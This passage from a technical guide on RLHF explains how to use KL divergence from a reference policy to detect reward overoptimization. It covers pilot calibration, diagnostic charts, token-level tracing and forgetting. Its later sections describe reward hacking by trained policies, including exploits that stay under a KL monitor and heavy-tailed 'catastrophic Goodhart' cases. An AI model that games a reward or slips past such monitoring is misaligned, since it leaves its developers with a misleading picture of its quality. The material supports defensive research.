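In published results, reward peaks at a KL divergence of a few nats to a few hundred, depending on the method, the reward model and the data, so a team can't copy a number from a paper. It can find the peak for its own setup with a pilot run.

1. Use the reward model, reference policy, training method, prompts and divergence estimator planned for the real run. A smaller policy saves money, but the evidence on policy size is mixed, so check the result at least once at full size.
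2. Train with little or no penalty until quality has clearly fallen. Save checkpoints at even intervals of training steps. Without a penalty, √KL grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the checkpoints will be about evenly spaced in √KL, for example at 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 nats. A penalty slows this growth, and later checkpoints can then be further apart.
3. Have each checkpoint answer several hundred or more prompts that training never used. Judges should compare these answers with the reference policy's answers, in random order and without knowing which is which. People are the best judges. A stronger reward model trained on separate data can cover more checkpoints, with people checking a few of them. If neither is available, Bai and colleagues' split-half method is a fallback, but shared mistakes will make its alarm late.
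4. Plot the judged quality and the proxy reward against √KL, and find the range of divergences where quality is highest. Use a fitted formula only to smooth between checkpoints.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by redrawing the prompts at random with replacement, refitting, and noting the peak each time. Repeat the pilot with another random seed or two, since a single run may be unusual.
6. Set the alarm at half the estimated peak or at the low end of the uncertainty range, whichever is lower.

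The third step needs many judgements. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two checkpoints' win rates, at two standard errors, takes about 2,200 comparisons for each checkpoint. Finding the exact peak is impractical. If the best checkpoint wins 65% of the time, one at twice its divergence would win roughly 64%, and telling them apart would take more than 15,000 comparisons each. But the team only needs to find the broad top of the curve and stay on its low-divergence side.

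Splitting the judgements by type of prompt also helps. Bai and colleagues found that their policy had overoptimized on harmlessness while it probably still had room to improve on helpfulness. Some of their earlier policies recommended therapy in reply to almost any sensitive question. An average over all prompts could still have been rising while harmlessness was overoptimized. If judged quality peaks much earlier on one type of prompt than on the others, that type should have its own divergence chart and alarm.

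If quality never falls during the pilot, the team knows only that the method was safe on average up to the highest divergence it tested. The team can't justify setting the alarm above that level.

### When to recalibrate

The alarm level needs recalibrating for each new reward model, even one that differs from the old one only in having more data, and for each round of repeated feedback. It also needs recalibrating after a change of training method or a switch between one reward model and an ensemble. Replacing or resetting the reference policy moves the zero point of the scale, and changing the estimator, the sampling temperature or the typical response length changes what a given number of nats means. A much more capable policy also needs a new pilot run, because it may find exploits that the old one couldn't.

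For smaller changes, such as a new learning rate or a modest shift in the mix of prompts, a spot check may be enough. The team judges a few hundred responses from a checkpoint near the alarm level and compares the win rate with the pilot's. With 500 comparisons for each win rate, the difference has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the check catches a large drop in quality but not a slow decline.

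## Watching a run and investigating an alarm

An alarm level helps a team decide when to look more closely at a run. The team can't predict from the alarm alone what they will find, because KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference but not whether it has improved. The divergence chart is much more useful alongside charts of metrics that respond to different kinds of change.

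### Charts to keep beside the divergence

The most important metric to watch alongside KL is held-out quality, meaning a score that training doesn't optimise, measured on prompts it doesn't use. Verma describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions by searching. Its reward gave points for correct answers and for good practices, such as basing the answer on the retrieved text. By step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50 and looked healthy, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The run collapsed completely around step 1,302.

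The held-out set has to be large enough to detect such a fall. The difference between 26.8% and 19.9% is 2.6 standard errors with 500 questions, but only 0.7 with 36, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. It is the average of −ln π over the tokens or responses that the policy writes, and it has an exact relation to the divergence:

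$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] - H(\pi)$$

The KL divergence is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability the reference model assigns to the policy's responses, minus the policy's entropy, H(π). The two terms are equal at the start of training. Suppose both begin at 60 nats per response and the divergence later reaches 15. If entropy has dropped to 45 and the cross-entropy is still 60, the policy has mostly become more certain, and its responses are about as likely under the reference as before. If the cross-entropy has instead risen to 75 with entropy unchanged, the policy is producing text that is much less likely under the reference. The training program already has both log-probabilities, so plotting the two terms separately takes almost no extra computation. A drop in entropy can still be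 harmful, since the policy could be concentrating on a bad behavior that the reference already had.

KL summed over a whole response grows with the number of tokens, so response length helps to interpret it. Methods such as GRPO learn from differences in reward among responses to the same prompt. When the reward spread (the standard deviation of those rewards) reaches zero, the reward no longer changes the policy, and a flat divergence means only that training has stalled.

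### Joint patterns

The table lists combinations that come up often, with the likeliest explanation and a quick first check. None of them is conclusive.

| What the charts show | What it suggests | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence jumps, proxy reward climbs, held-out quality stalls or falls | Reward exploitation | Read the responses with the highest log-ratios |
| Divergence, proxy reward and held-out quality all rise | Useful learning, at least on average | Break held-out quality down by type of prompt |
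| Divergence climbs, proxy reward stays flat | Drift that earns nothing, often from too high a learning rate or a badly placed penalty | Gradient size, and the divergence between sampler and trainer |
| Divergence spikes, entropy and reward spread fall towards zero | Collapse onto one kind of answer | Compare several responses to the same prompt |
| Whole-response divergence and length rise, per-token divergence stays flat | Longer answers | Whether the extra length brings more correct answers |
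| Proxy reward rises, held-out quality falls, format errors appear only in evaluation | A mismatch between training and evaluation prompts | Compare the two prompts exactly as the model receives them |
| Divergence stays flat, proxy reward rises, held-out quality falls | An exploit that needs little divergence, or a controller holding the divergence down | The penalty coefficient, then the highest-reward responses |

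Verma's catalogue gives rough timings for several of these failures. Collapse onto one answer comes earliest, around steps 20 to 50. One kind of exploitation, in which the policy satisfies the reward with repetitive or nonsensical text, usually appears between steps 50 and 150. The divergence rises while a separate model's quality ratings fall. Slower drift, in which the reward and the divergence both climb while held-out quality falls, typically appears between steps 100 and 300.

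In a related failure that is easy to mistake for progress, the median response gets longer and many answers are still correct, but accuracy has stopped improving. Verma traces this to a training loss that averages over tokens in a way that favours wordy correct answers, and recommends charting the number of tokens per correct answer, which rises during the failure, usually between steps 100 and 200. The remedy is to change how the loss averages over tokens and to cap response length, since raising the KL penalty would not correct the averaging.

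### Thresholds and lead times

For a dashboard, Verma suggests acting when per-token entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, or when the divergence from the reference exceeds about 0.5. He also recommends clipping the gradient norm at 1.0 and watching the rate of badly formatted outputs. He presents these numbers as starting points. The divergence threshold needs particular care because he doesn't specify in his chapter on dashboards whether it is per token or per response. For a 1,000-token response, a threshold of 0.5 nats per token allows a total of 500 nats, a thousand times more than a threshold of 0.5 nats per response.

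The entropy floor doesn't transfer well either. One of his coding runs started at an entropy of 0.42 and his first search-agent run at 0.188, so the search run started much closer to the same floor. A team can set better thresholds from the normal range in its own pilot runs.

Verma also states that most failed runs show warning signs on these charts 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. He doesn't say how many runs this claim is based on. The book indexes 21 runs in its four main training programs, but its worked example of an early warning covers only one, in which a 14-billion-parameter model was trained to fix software bugs. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and he says the drop was visible about 30 steps before the reward made the failure obvious. The KL divergence also spiked, but he lists it as a secondary sign. All the runs in the book used one to eight GPUs,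 and larger systems with different batch sizes and learning rates could fail over quite different numbers of steps.

In his account, entropy tends to change first, then the divergence, and finally the reward and held-out scores. If that order holds, a team that watches only the divergence gets less warning than one that also watches entropy. A held-out score may also still look fine when the divergence triggers an alarm, so the team should measure it again some tens of steps later.

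An early signal can also be wrong, so Verma doesn't stop a run on low entropy alone. Low entropy triggers only a warning and a saved checkpoint. Verma stops the run if the reward spread has also collapsed and held-out quality isn't improving. If divergence spikes and held-out quality is falling, Verma stops the run or goes back to an earlier checkpoint.

His main example of harmless narrowing is limited by a small evaluation. A search agent gained 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points on two question sets while its entropy declined, but with about 36 questions per set, the gains amount to roughly three and two questions. The rule is still sensible, since a policy that learns to answer correctly will usually become more certain.

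### From the alarm to the responses

When the alarm goes off, the team should save a checkpoint and use it to generate new responses to a fixed set of prompts. The team should then score these with the original reference and compare them with responses from a checkpoint saved before the KL rose. The new sample guards against estimation errors from stale weights and sampling settings. If the rise disappears in the new sample, the problem is in the measurement.

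Checking for very negative log-ratios is a simple way to detect sampling or scoring errors. When responses come from the policy, the probability of a log-ratio below −c is at most e⁻ᶜ, because the policy gives each such response less than e⁻ᶜ times its reference probability, and the reference probabilities sum to at most one. A whole-response log-ratio below −10 should therefore occur less than once in 22,000 responses on average. If several appear in a batch of a few hundred, the program has sampled or scored something incorrectly.

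The next step is to find out how widely the rise is spread across responses. If the mean divergence has gone from 8 nats to 14, every response may have risen by 6 nats, or 95% may be unchanged while the other 5% have jumped to 128. A change in style across all responses would produce the first pattern, and a template that the policy uses for one kind of request would produce the second. A histogram of log-ratios or a breakdown by type of prompt will distinguish the two.

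The next step is to rank the responses by log-ratio and read the top few dozen in full. It helps to rank them both by total and by average per token, because long answers fill the first list and short, strange ones are easier to see in the second. Also reading the responses with the highest proxy rewards will catch exploits that have high probability under the reference. A few randomly chosen responses show what is now normal.

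Reading usually produces a suspect, such as a stock opening or a new fondness for tables. The team can then calculate how much of the divergence the suspect explains. If a feature appears in a share q of the policy's responses and a share p of the reference's, the chain rule splits the divergence into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \underbrace{q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\text{whether the feature appears}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{average divergence given the feature's presence or absence}}_{\text{everything else}}$$

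*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found tables in 0.7% of the older version's responses and 13.9% of the newer one's. A reader would easily notice this twentyfold increase, but if the older release were the reference, the choice of whether to include a table would account for only 0.29 nats of KL divergence. A team that found only a change like this after an unexplained rise of 6 nats would still need to look for other causes.

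### Tracing the divergence to tokens

Token-level scores show where in a response the policy and the reference model differ. The log-ratio of each sampled token is the quickest measure. The divergence between the two full next-token distributions is less noisy and also detects differences at positions where the policy happened to sample a token that is likely under both models.

Kempf and colleagues tested a method of this kind. They generated responses with one Gemini release, ran both releases over the text, and gave each position the score

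$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_i}{H_{1,i} + H_{2,i}}$$

where the denominator adds the entropies of the two models' next-token distributions. They approximated the divergence from the 20 most likely tokens. The division is meant to pick out positions where the models actively disagree and pass over those where both are unsure. If each model is 99% certain of a different token, for instance, the divergence is 4.5 nats and the score is about 40. A position with a divergence of 0.5 nats where each model has an entropy of 2 nats scores only 0.125.

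At the highest-scoring positions, which they call fork tokens, they had each model write 20 short continuations and asked a language model to describe the differences. The differences were real but mostly in formatting, and they showed little of interest about behaviour. On a linear algebra problem, one release began its equation with a double dollar sign in all 20 continuations and the other with a single one. On a request for an anniversary message, one release wrote headings with hash marks and the other used bold text.

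Some of this may come from the score itself. Dividing by entropy favours positions where both models are nearly certain, as they often are about formatting. A change in the advice a model gives can start where many wordings are possible, and the score would rank that position lower. The experiment also compared two product releases, and a policy trained on a flawed reward might produce different results. Still, anyone who ranks tokens by divergence should expect a lot of punctuation near the top.

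Comparing whole responses worked better for finding changes in behaviour. In the same study, a language model described the differences between pairs of responses, and a program grouped the descriptions. One test used a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The comparison showed that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice and that its responses averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model. The harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of held-out comparisons, so someone reading 30 random pairs would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none.

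The choice of prompts limits what any such search can find. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female, and their methods missed the assumption. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. An investigation should therefore use the training prompts that triggered the alarm as well as a general-purpose set.

### Where the divergence usually sits

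High divergence over the first tokens of a response is not necessarily suspicious, because ordinary training can produce it. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured the divergence at each position between a Llama 3 model trained by direct preference optimization and the supervised model it started from. The divergence was high over the first tokens and fell substantially as the response went on. The study used 1,000 instructions, put the trained policy first in the divergence, and estimated the divergence from 1,000 sampled tokens per position.

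In another experiment, the trained model wrote only the first part of each response and the supervised model wrote the rest. This gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than blending the two models' probabilities throughout. A reward model scored the responses, so the result shows where the improvement in score begins, but people might value the later text differently.

Divergence is concentrated early in a response partly because of how it is measured. The reference scores each token given everything the policy has already written. Suppose the reference would open with a heading in 1% of responses and the policy always does. The first heading adds 4.6 nats. After that, the reference may give each further heading a probability of 0.9, so each one adds only 0.1 nats. Low divergence late in a response therefore means that the reference and the policy assign similar probabilities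 given the text so far, even if the reference would rarely have produced that text itself.

Training with automatic checkers also changes the model's predictions at few token positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two. It is symmetric and can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. On responses to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, more than 83% of token positions had almost no divergence in the version trained with the DAPO recipe, which has no KL penalty. The figure was over 98% with the more constrained SimpleRL recipe. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions.

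In both reinforcement learning versions, the average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where answers get their final format. Individual responses varied widely around this average. A token's identity was a poor guide to its divergence. "The" was among the most common words at high-divergence positions, yet most uses of it showed hardly any divergence.

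These few positions had a large effect on accuracy. When the researchers inserted a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's responses, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's responses lowered accuracy to the base level.

A per-token average can hide sparse changes. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token response each contribute 0.5 nats and the rest contribute nothing, the total is 10 nats but the average is only 0.01. An exploit could be as sparse as a good change, so sparsity doesn't distinguish the two. Comparing where the divergence falls at different points in training is more informative. If it was mostly in the opening of each response for 500 steps and has since moved to the closing lines, those are the lines to read.

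The swapping experiment could also help find where a suspicious behaviour begins. An investigator can take a response that shows the behaviour, replace the policy's token at a high-divergence position with one sampled from the reference, and have the policy finish the response from there 20 times. If the behaviour mostly disappears, it began at or near that token. If it keeps appearing, the token was probably incidental, and the policy can produce the behaviour without it.

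### Does the change serve the task?

After finding what changed, the team still has to determine whether it is an improvement or an exploit, because the two can look alike on every divergence chart. The most direct test is to remove the change and compare the responses with and without it. Suppose the policy has begun to end its answers with a sentence claiming that it has checked every fact. The team removes the sentence from 200 responses, scores both versions with the reward model, and asks people which version they prefer without telling them which was edited. If the score drops clearly but people choose the edited version about half the time, the sentence is raising the reward without making the responses better for people. With 200 comparisons the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a strong preference.

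A useful control is to add the same sentence to the reference model's responses, which shows whether it raises the reward in other contexts too. This also helps rule out the possibility that removing the sentence lowered the score only because the remaining text sounded abrupt.

Some changes, such as a more confident tone or a different way of reasoning, can't be edited out of a response. For these, the team can sort existing responses by how strongly they show the change and compare judged quality among responses of similar length and topic. This gives weaker evidence than editing does, because responses that differ in tone will differ in other ways too. Judges should also check claims against sources where they can. People approved of the copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' study even though the researchers hadn't wanted the model to copy, so approval alone doesn't show that a change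 is an improvement.

If the change is exploitation, continuing from the current checkpoint with a larger penalty is risky because the policy has already learned the exploit. Returning to a checkpoint from before the rise and correcting the reward addresses the cause. If the change serves the task, the team can continue, but it should record the explanation and the divergence at that point so that it can compare them with the next alarm.

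### False alarms

Many alarms have harmless causes, and a new format is probably the most common. A policy that adopts a house style raises its divergence in every response, as in the example of the headings. One way to test for this is to give the reference a prompt that asks for the same format, keep the policy on its usual prompt, and measure the divergence again. If most of the rise disappears, the format was responsible. Because the two models have different prompts, the result is only for diagnosis and shouldn't replace the figure on the chart.

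Longer responses raise the total KL divergence even if the divergence per token hasn't increased. Calculating it over only the first 200 tokens of each response removes most of this effect. That can hide a problem that appears only late in long responses, so this measure works best plotted alongside the total.

Real gains in skill also require some divergence, especially on problems that the reference rarely solved. The team can check whether such gains explain the rise in KL by comparing it with the gain in accuracy on each prompt. It is reassuring if KL has grown mostly on newly solved problems, provided the answers are correct for the right reasons. If it has grown most on prompts that the reference already handled well, the gain in skill doesn't explain the rise.

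Bugs tend to produce sudden jumps in KL. A restarted run may load the wrong reference checkpoint, or a software update may change the template that formats the prompts. The quickest test is to recompute the KL on responses saved before the jump, using the current code and the policy checkpoint that generated them. If the result doesn't match the old figure, the code or the reference has changed. Comparing the saved fingerprints of the prompt template will show whether the template is the cause.

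The divergence can also overshoot its target temporarily. This is likely with an adaptive controller when the policy moves quickly, because β rises slowly and the divergence can run well past the target before it falls. The team should still spend a few minutes comparing responses from the peak with responses from after the fall, because the policy may have found an exploit during the overshoot and kept a version of it that requires less divergence.

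### What a high divergence does predict

Even when an alarm does not involve exploitation, it may still point to a real problem, because a model that moves far from its starting point can lose abilities that the new training never exercises. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which had a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and trained dozens of models with different settings.

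Six benchmarks of unrelated abilities, including general knowledge, common sense and programming, measured forgetting in the language models. Models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised models with similar scores on the new task forgot much more, especially after training on mathematics.

The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicted forgetting regardless of the training method. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts, did so consistently, while the size of the weight changes and the sparsity of the updates did not. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes comes from a small image classifier that was trained to recognise digits and clothing, then trained further to tell odd digits from even ones. For the language models, the same kind of quadratic fit gave an R² of 0.71, which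 is strong, but individual models could still fall well above or below the curve.

The small classifier allowed a more direct test. Any odd digit counted as a correct label for an odd image, so many sets of labels were equally accurate. The researchers calculated the set that required the least divergence and used it for supervised training. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the distribution a model ends up with than on the algorithm that produced it, at least in a network this simple.

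Their divergence is KL(reference ‖ policy), the opposite order from the usual RLHF chart, so a team that wants to use their result should chart this version separately. This takes little compute because the reference never changes. The team can generate the reference's responses once, store them with their log-probabilities, and score the same text with each new policy checkpoint. The average of ln(π_ref/π) over those responses estimates this divergence.

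In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) asked which part of reinforcement learning protects a model's older abilities. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. They measured forgetting on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety test sets. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised training, across tasks and in both model families. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised training, but the models then didn't reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

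Chen and colleagues then tested whether the KL penalty protected against forgetting. The penalty uses KL(policy ‖ reference), the usual order. GRPO with a coefficient of 0.05 and GRPO with no penalty had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following. The researchers attribute the protection to training on the policy's own current responses. Supervised training on correct answers from the starting model still caused substantial forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it considerably.

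Their theoretical explanation also uses both orders of KL divergence, but to measure distance to an ideal final policy, whereas a monitoring chart shows distance to the reference policy. Supervised training minimises KL(ideal ‖ policy), and penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL(policy ‖ ideal). In a simulation with bell-shaped distributions, a policy with a single peak forgot slightly more under the reinforcement learning objective. When the policy had separate peaks for old and new knowledge, that objective left the old peak nearly intact, while the supervised objective reduced the policy's overlap with the old peak by 12%. The researchers argue that language models are closer to the case with several peaks.

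Both studies attribute the smaller losses under reinforcement learning to training on the model's own responses. Neither gives a divergence, in nats, at which forgetting becomes serious. A high divergence is therefore a good reason to rerun the benchmarks that the starting model passed, including its safety tests, even when held-out quality on the new task is still rising.

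## Exploits that need little divergence

The investigations described so far begin when the KL divergence rises, so a team that relies on them will miss exploits that hardly raise it. The minimum divergence that a new behaviour can produce is easy to calculate and depends on how often the reference policy already behaves that way.

### The minimum for a single behaviour

Take a behaviour that appears in a share p of the reference's responses and a share q of the policy's. In the chain-rule split used earlier to explain an alarm, the part for everything else can't be negative, which leaves a lower bound:

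$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A policy can reach this minimum by multiplying the reference probability of every response that shows the behaviour by q/p and that of every other response by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The relative probabilities within each group then stay the same. The optimum of the penalised objective has this form when the reward depends only on whether the behaviour appears.

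| Share of reference's responses | Share of policy's responses | Minimum divergence (nats) | Per token, over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 | 0.0016 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.036 | 0.00004 |
| One in a million | 1% | 0.082 | 0.00008 |
| One in a million | 100% | 13.8 | 0.014 |

In a product that answers a million requests a day, a rise in the rate of bad answers from 0.01% to 1% would be serious, because 100 bad answers a day would become 10,000. Yet that rise adds less than a twentieth of the 0.8 nats of KL divergence that an ordinary mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer can add over a thousand tokens.

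The bound also gives the highest rate a behaviour can reach within a KL budget. With K nats, a policy can show in every response any behaviour that the reference shows with probability e⁻ᴷ or more. For 10 nats, that threshold is about one response in 22,000. Rarer behaviours can't appear in every response, but they can still become common. A budget of 10 nats would allow a one-in-a-million behaviour in 76% of responses and a one-in-a-trillion behaviour in 39%. Only a behaviour with zero probability under the reference is ruled out completely, and a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability.

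Averaging over prompts further reduces the divergence an exploit needs. If the policy always shows a behaviour that the reference policy shows one time in a million, but does so only on the 1% of prompts that ask for medical advice, the average divergence rises by 0.14 nats.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

An exploit also has to pay. Kwa and colleagues asked how much proxy reward a policy can gain when its divergence must stay very small. The answer depends on the tail of the reward distribution under the reference, meaning how quickly the probability of a reward above t falls as t grows. Write that probability as F̄(t). The distribution is heavy-tailed if F̄(t) eventually falls more slowly than every exponential:

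$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,\bar F(t) = \infty \quad\text{for every } a>0$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed.

Their Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution, some other distribution has a mean as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as small as you like. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The mean goes up by at least about c, because a share c/t of outcomes is now worth more than t each. By the lower bound above, which this construction attains, the divergence is at most about

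$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, ln(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose rewards follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a probability t⁻² of exceeding t. The average reward is then 2, and rewards above t average 2t. The table shows what it takes to raise the overall average by 10 using only outcomes above a threshold t.

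| Threshold | Share of responses above it | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.0049 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00007 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same gain in mean reward with less divergence by favoring more extreme outcomes. Light-tailed rewards don't allow this. If F̄(t) is e⁻ᵗ, raising the mean by 10 requires a divergence of at least 7.6 nats, and for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 it requires at least 50. Theorem 2 shows that for any light-tailed reward, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does. The proof uses the fact that reweighting outcomes by the exponential of their reward raises the mean with the least divergence. If the reweighting is mild enough, the resulting mean is finite for a light tail, but it is never finite for a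 heavy one.

These two theorems concern reward distributions, and Theorem 3 extends the first to language models. It uses a new policy that multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by a factor that depends only on that response's reward. By the chain rule, the divergence between the two policies then equals the divergence between their reward distributions. Conditioning on the text so far gives the new policy's next-token probabilities, so a language model could in principle represent that policy.

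The proxy reward U is again the sum of the true reward V and an error X. If X has a heavy tail and V a light one, some policies have an enormous average U and almost no divergence from the reference. By Theorem 2, applied to V, their average true reward is barely higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, since the theorem shows that the optimisation achieves almost nothing, not that it makes the average response worse.

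In Theorem 4, the reassuring counterpart, the optimal policy's average V grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero, provided that X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. The optimal policy reweights responses by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because X and V are independent, the factor exp(X/β) doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy ends up with the same distribution of true rewards as if the developers had trained on V directly.

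The contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error also appears without KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also considered an optimiser that picks at random among responses with U above a threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, as the threshold rises, the average V tends back to its starting value when the error is heavy-tailed and to infinity when it is light-tailed. A very large sum of two heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one extreme value, which here is the error.

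### Looking for heavy tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 2. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama 2 texts were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. They included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but a standard estimator of tail weight was consistent with a light tail.

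Sampling reveals little about events rarer than one in 30,000, so the researchers also used a method designed for finding jailbreaks to search directly for sequences that Starling would score highly. The 13.35-nat policy described earlier writes the best sequence they found 1% of the time. The printed formula for that divergence, 0.01 × (ln 0.01 − 1339.70), has a sign error and would give a negative number. Changing the minus to a plus gives the stated 13.35. The policy raises the average reward by only 0.0257, a figure that follows only if the average reward of Llama 2's own responses was −0.3329, not +0.3329 as printed.

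For comparison, a policy could use 13.35 nats to draw every response from the top 1/630,000 of the reference's responses, ranked by reward. The strange sequence was therefore a very inefficient use of divergence. But the search tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it may have missed better ones.

Kwa and colleagues had to create the heavy tail themselves to see the failure in training. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added an error term that grew very rapidly with the number of times a response used "the". Then they trained a 1-billion-parameter model using PPO and a controller that targeted a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, responses were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later responses consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. The researchers point out that clipping the reward would have prevented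 this.

### What the heavy-tail argument leaves open

A reward with an upper limit can't produce catastrophic Goodhart in this form. The simplest case is an automatic checker that gives 0 or 1, where a response that appears 0.05% of the time can add at most 0.0005 to the average reward. Limiting the reward has drawbacks when extreme outcomes matter. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a trading program trained on clipped profits gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. A bounded reward also still permits the exploits in the first table. A policy that fools a checker half the time, where the reference did so 1% of the time, needs 1.61 nats of KL divergence regardless of the shape of the reward's tails.

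The theorems also prove only that certain policies exist, not that training will find them. An outcome with a probability of 10⁻⁸ has about a 1% chance of appearing in a run that samples a million responses, and training can't reinforce a response that it never samples. The experiment with "the" worked because each extra "the" earned a bit more reward, so training could improve gradually. Exploits that can be learned gradually like this are probably the ones to worry about. Kwa and colleagues think that an ordinary penalised run is more likely to end with both a high reward and a high divergence.

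They are more pessimistic about runs that cap the divergence or steer it towards a target. They argue informally that a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme its exploits are. More extreme exploits get more reward but add more divergence, so the policy has to reduce divergence elsewhere. Once the exploits get an enormous reward, exploiting less often would lose far more reward than letting the quality of ordinary responses fall back towards its starting level. They therefore expect the true reward to end up near its starting value.

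The most doubtful assumption behind the reassuring results is that error and true reward are independent. The open reward models looked light-tailed, and with independence Theorem 4 would then predict steady improvement, yet Gao and colleagues' gold scores rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward are linked, because responses that the proxy overrates may have features that people dislike. They give an example in which light tails don't guarantee improvement without independence. The true reward V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error X is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Selecting for higher proxy reward U therefore selects for large errors, which occur only when V is in that range. The paper gives the limit of V as 0, but it should be 1, because responses with V near 1 need a slightly smaller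 error to pass the threshold. The true reward stops improving in either case.

### Later work on tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also proved that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for a high measure raises the goal without limit, whatever the correlation between them. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' example, because the variables there are not jointly normal.

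In their heavy-tailed case, the goal's value is never negative, and large errors occur mostly when it is close to zero. As selection on the measure becomes stricter, the goal's average falls to zero, the worst possible value and a worse result than any in Kwa and colleagues' theorems. Perhaps surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. A team would therefore need to know both how heavy the tail is and what the badly overrated responses have in common.

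Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

The Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence as its order α approaches 1. Higher orders average a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so a few responses with very large ratios dominate the result. In the Pareto example, the KL divergence falls from 0.27 to 0.00007 nats as the threshold rises, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 3.3 nats at all three thresholds, so targeting more extreme outcomes no longer lowers the divergence the exploit needs.

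Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed budget of Rényi divergence limits the gain in proxy reward for one class of heavy-tailed reward distributions. Their proof doesn't cover power laws such as the Pareto example, which have heavier tails. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

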